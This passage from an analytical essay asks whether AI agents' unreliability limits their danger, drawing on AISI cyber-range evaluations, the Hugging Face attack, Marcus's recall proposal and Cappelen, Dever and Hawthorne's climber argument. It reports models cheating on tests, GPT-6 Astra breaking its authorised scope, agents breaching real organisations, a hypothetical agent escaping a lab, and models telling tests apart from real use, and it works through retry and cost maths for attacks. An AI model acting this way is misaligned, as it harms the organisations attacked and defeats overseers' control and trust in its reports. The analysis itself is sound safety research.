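The last row assumes that both models attempted the same number of tasks. The results for Astra are compatible because it may stay within its limits more often in everyday work and still be more likely to break them when doing so would help it complete a difficult task. If so, a company that looked only at Astra's average behaviour would have seen an improvement and missed that its worst behaviour had become worse.

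The figures for cheating come from a separate AISI study of five models, in which each test had clear rules and an intended path to the solution. The Decoder reports that all five sometimes cheated, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models. Each successive OpenAI model was better at hacking, but there is no clear sign that they cheated less.

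### GPT-6.1 Astra and the call for a recall

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI saw in GPT-6 Astra. An agent can leave its scope through carelessness or on purpose, and the reported result is too general to show which happened. The decision does show that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to give up the launch. By 1 December AISI had tested the hacking ability of another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

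Gary Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, called on 26 September for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents already on the market. He was responding to an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. That count is alarming, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face experiments alone.

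Marcus (2026) repeated the call on 10 October in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, after the *New York Times* reported a fairly serious incident involving Anthropic's agents. He compared the agents to cars that nobody should drive again until the maker fixes their defective brakes. He considered the US government's request for more disclosure far too weak. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left a job at an AI company, as saying that the industry's internal controls are nowhere near what people expect of a nuclear power facility.

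Here Marcus relies on the hazard claim and not the hybrid one, since an agent has to be quite capable before anyone needs to recall it. His proposal is also practical because nobody has to decide first whether an agent's behavior was an accident or the result of wrong goals. For example, Cruise recalled 950 cars because of what they might do to a pedestrian, without needing any account of the cars' goals.

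But a recall from the market wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests and mostly from a model used inside the company. AISI's incident also happened during testing, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems after a configuration error left a testing environment connected to the internet. A recall would protect the public from agents that customers run, which may well have the same tendencies, but to prevent incidents like these it would also have to cover developers' internal use. It would also take agents away from the many people who use them without causing trouble.

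Developers have mostly responded to the incidents by defending or improving their safeguards, though the shelved launch is an exception. OpenAI can point to Astra's lower rate of violations and to the classifiers that AISI switched off. This only partly answers Marcus, who worries about rare serious failures rather than the average. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may also be necessary, but that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

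Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judged in a July statement of research priorities that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The Replit case supports this. Keeping the live database out of the agent's reach would have protected it whether or not the deletion was an accident. The Hugging Face case is less reassuring, because OpenAI had tried to isolate those agents and failed.

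## 2025 to 2026: whether unreliability limits the danger

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that didn't exist. There is a serious case that unreliability like this might protect people. Organisations are slow to give important work to a system that keeps making mistakes, so it seldom gets the chance to do much damage. Even when it does, it will probably bungle one of the many steps that a very harmful plan usually takes. Its frequent small failures also let people find out what is wrong with it before much depends on it.

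### Slow adoption where errors are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect the adoption of AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

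They think adoption is slowest where errors are costly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think a major reason is that a complex model is hard to test for every condition in which it may be used. Their example is Epic's sepsis model, which used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That gave away the answer in testing but was no use for an early warning. However, hospitals used the model for years before outsiders showed how badly it worked, which counts against the claim that adoption is slow where errors are costly.

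Narayanan and Kapoor also think that adoption filters out dangerous systems, because organisations try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them or ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies that are careless about this tend to suffer, and point out that Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber.

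Their analysis leaves out military AI. They accept that social media companies arguably neglected safety under competitive pressure, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They also accept that regulators might act too late if adoption became very rapid, but in 2025 they had not seen such rapid adoption in consequential work.

Such a filter catches only the faults that appear in minor work. It might well have let through GPT-6 Astra, which did better than its predecessor on ordinary tasks but worse in AISI's attack simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internals and using other AI to detect deception. They may be right, but then good detection provides the protection, rather than the system's unreliability.

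The attack on Hugging Face is a bigger problem for their view. They hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but this attack came from OpenAI's own tests.

### What companies did in 2026

Some companies did hold back unreliable systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons because they weren't reliable enough. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. That decision doesn't support the argument, because Anthropic's reason was that the model was too powerful.

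Other unreliable systems went into use anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, relying on safeguards to block the kind of attack the model had carried out in simulation. Tesla's supervised driving system was in about 3.2 million vehicles while regulators investigated whether it could detect when its cameras were failing. Staff can also start using AI before their institution has decided whether to trust it, which is how invented quotations got into two federal judges' rulings.

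Estimates of overall AI use depend on whether people count users or hours. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours are a better guide than user counts to economic effects but a worse guide to danger, since one hour of careless use can cause a serious accident.

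Unreliability also slows careful people more than careless ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there are no standard methods of quality assurance. Attackers don't need quality assurance because they can accept a tool that fails nine times in ten, whereas a hospital can't accept one that breaks its network one time in ten.

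### One chance or many

The argument that an unreliable system will fail at a long plan works well if the system has only one chance. Suppose an agent has to copy itself out of a secure laboratory before anyone notices. If the plan has 20 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and the agent can't repair a mistake, it succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A 90% success rate would require each step to work about 99.5% of the time.

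Now suppose a criminal's agent succeeds in breaking into a company's network in 30% of attempts, and the criminal can try again after a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 97%

The agent is less reliable than the one in the laboratory but much more likely to do harm. A hacker also knows at once whether an attack has worked, as a mathematician using Lean knows whether a proof is valid, and so doesn't mistake failures for successes.

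How many times an attacker can try depends partly on the cost of a failed attempt. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a full-length simulated attack on a company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the openly available GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models completed only part of the attack. But even if a model cost ten times as much as Opus and succeeded 30% of the time, each success would cost about $2,800 on average ($850 ÷ 0.3).

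Detection can make a failure much more expensive. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught or shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

s / (s + d(1 − s))

| Chance that a failure ends the attacks (d) | Success with s = 30% | Success with s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 1% |
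| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |

Unreliability protects people mainly where defenders notice failed attempts. An attacker who fails 99 times in 100 still has an even chance of eventually succeeding if defenders hardly ever notice, but even a fairly capable attacker gets only one try if every failure gives them away.

These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose that 30% of companies have a weakness that the agent always finds, and the other 70% have none it can use. The average success rate is still 30%, but ten attempts on the same company are no more likely to succeed than one, while ten attempts on ten different companies still succeed at least once 97% of the time. Correlated failures therefore make repeated attacks on one company less likely to succeed, but they do little to stop a criminal who is willing to attack any company.

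### AISI's 32-step attack

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. In the closest case to an autonomous attack, an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, the attacker automated 80% to 90% of the effort and people stepped in only for critical decisions.

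Two months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a model that had completed an entire simulated attack by itself. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

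In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the 32-step attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

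If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model couldn't repair mistakes, finishing 3 times in 10 would require 96.3% success per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. Reducing the errors per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the success rate. Unreliability protects people when a harmful plan is long, because the system is likely to fail before finishing it, but that protection can disappear quickly as the system improves.

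Strictly speaking, the April result did not contradict the February statement, since a system that fails seven times in ten is not reliable. But it removed any comfort people might have drawn from that statement. Some of the ten attempts on the same network succeeded, so retrying after a failure would have helped.

However, AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. The test had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. In the formula above, this amounts to setting d to zero. The result is good evidence that a model can plan and sustain a long attack, and AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The result doesn't show how often the model would get caught in a well-defended network.

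Tests with defences have had mixed results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems on more realistic networks, with a two-hour limit per task. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks that started from a foothold inside a network and 16.1% of those that started from a web application. Agents sometimes changed their attack code in ways that got past a machine's defences.

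The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a defended network, without extra software. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), warns that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

Booz Allen also claims that its countermeasures reduced autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen sells such products, so the figure needs an independent check. Even if it is right, a 95% reduction would lower a 30% success rate to 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once, unless the defences also made it hard to keep trying.

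AISI has since built a hardened range, and by early December Help Net Security had reported that models had beaten that one too. Agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, though hundreds of them took part in the attack.

### Small failures as warnings

Failures sometimes lead to improvements, as they did at Uber and Replit. But a warning helps only if somebody notices it and passes it on, and Cruise did not pass one on in its written report to the federal government. A model's behavior in tests can also conceal a problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

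The warnings also become rarer as a system improves, perhaps faster than the disasters do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 small errors for every disaster. Its developer then removes 99% of the small errors, which are easy to find, but only half of the disasters. People now see 20 small errors per disaster instead of 1,000. The system is safer, but people get far less practice in recognising its faults.

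### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that making AI safer now may make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

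Their argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure will certainly occur. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be by then. And we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

A "failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a deleted database doesn't count. If the damage AI could do doubles every year, and a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, a safety measure that only delays the failure by three years would raise the number of deaths to 80,000.

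Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later. They call their conclusion highly implausible and present the argument partly as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. They discuss three replies.

*Optimism* argues that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of a disaster is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19%. But if the damage a disaster would cause also doubles every year, the expected damage stays roughly the same each year, and the total keeps growing. For optimism to be justified, the chance of failure has to fall faster than the damage rises.

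Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unreliability limits the danger. They argue that safety requires precision and depends on fallible people and devices, while almost any powerful but careless action can do damage. They add that using AI to improve safety wouldn't be enough even if its powers to protect and to harm grew equally, because harm would still sometimes get ahead for a while, and the result would be worse the later this happened.

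*Mitigation* means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that limiting damage also depends on fallible people, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they make climbing safer and the climber can grab them as she falls.

*Holism* considers what follows the first failure. A larger failure might teach people more, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a catastrophe. The worst may also be coming anyway, and then preventing smaller disasters on the way still saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues doubt each of these claims, though they admit that the last is complicated and that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a sufficiently bad failure would end all further climbing.

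The weakest premise is that failure is certain. A disaster with 10,000 deaths is quite possible, but nobody has shown that it has to happen. The premise that safety lets AI become more powerful before it fails is more persuasive, because companies give more work and wider access to agents that make fewer mistakes. Deliberately leaving agents unreliable would be a poor response, since it would harm current users, and a 30% success rate is already enough for an attacker who can try many times.

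The argument supports being careful about which safety measures accompany greater reliability. Keeping a live database out of an agent's reach limits the damage the agent can do, however capable it becomes. Reducing its error rate and then giving it access to the database does not provide the same protection.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that the climber example doesn't fit the main safety measure people are calling for, a pause in AI development. A pause would be like persuading the climber to stop at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues might not be troubled by this, since they suggest their argument could support a ban on certain kinds of AI research.
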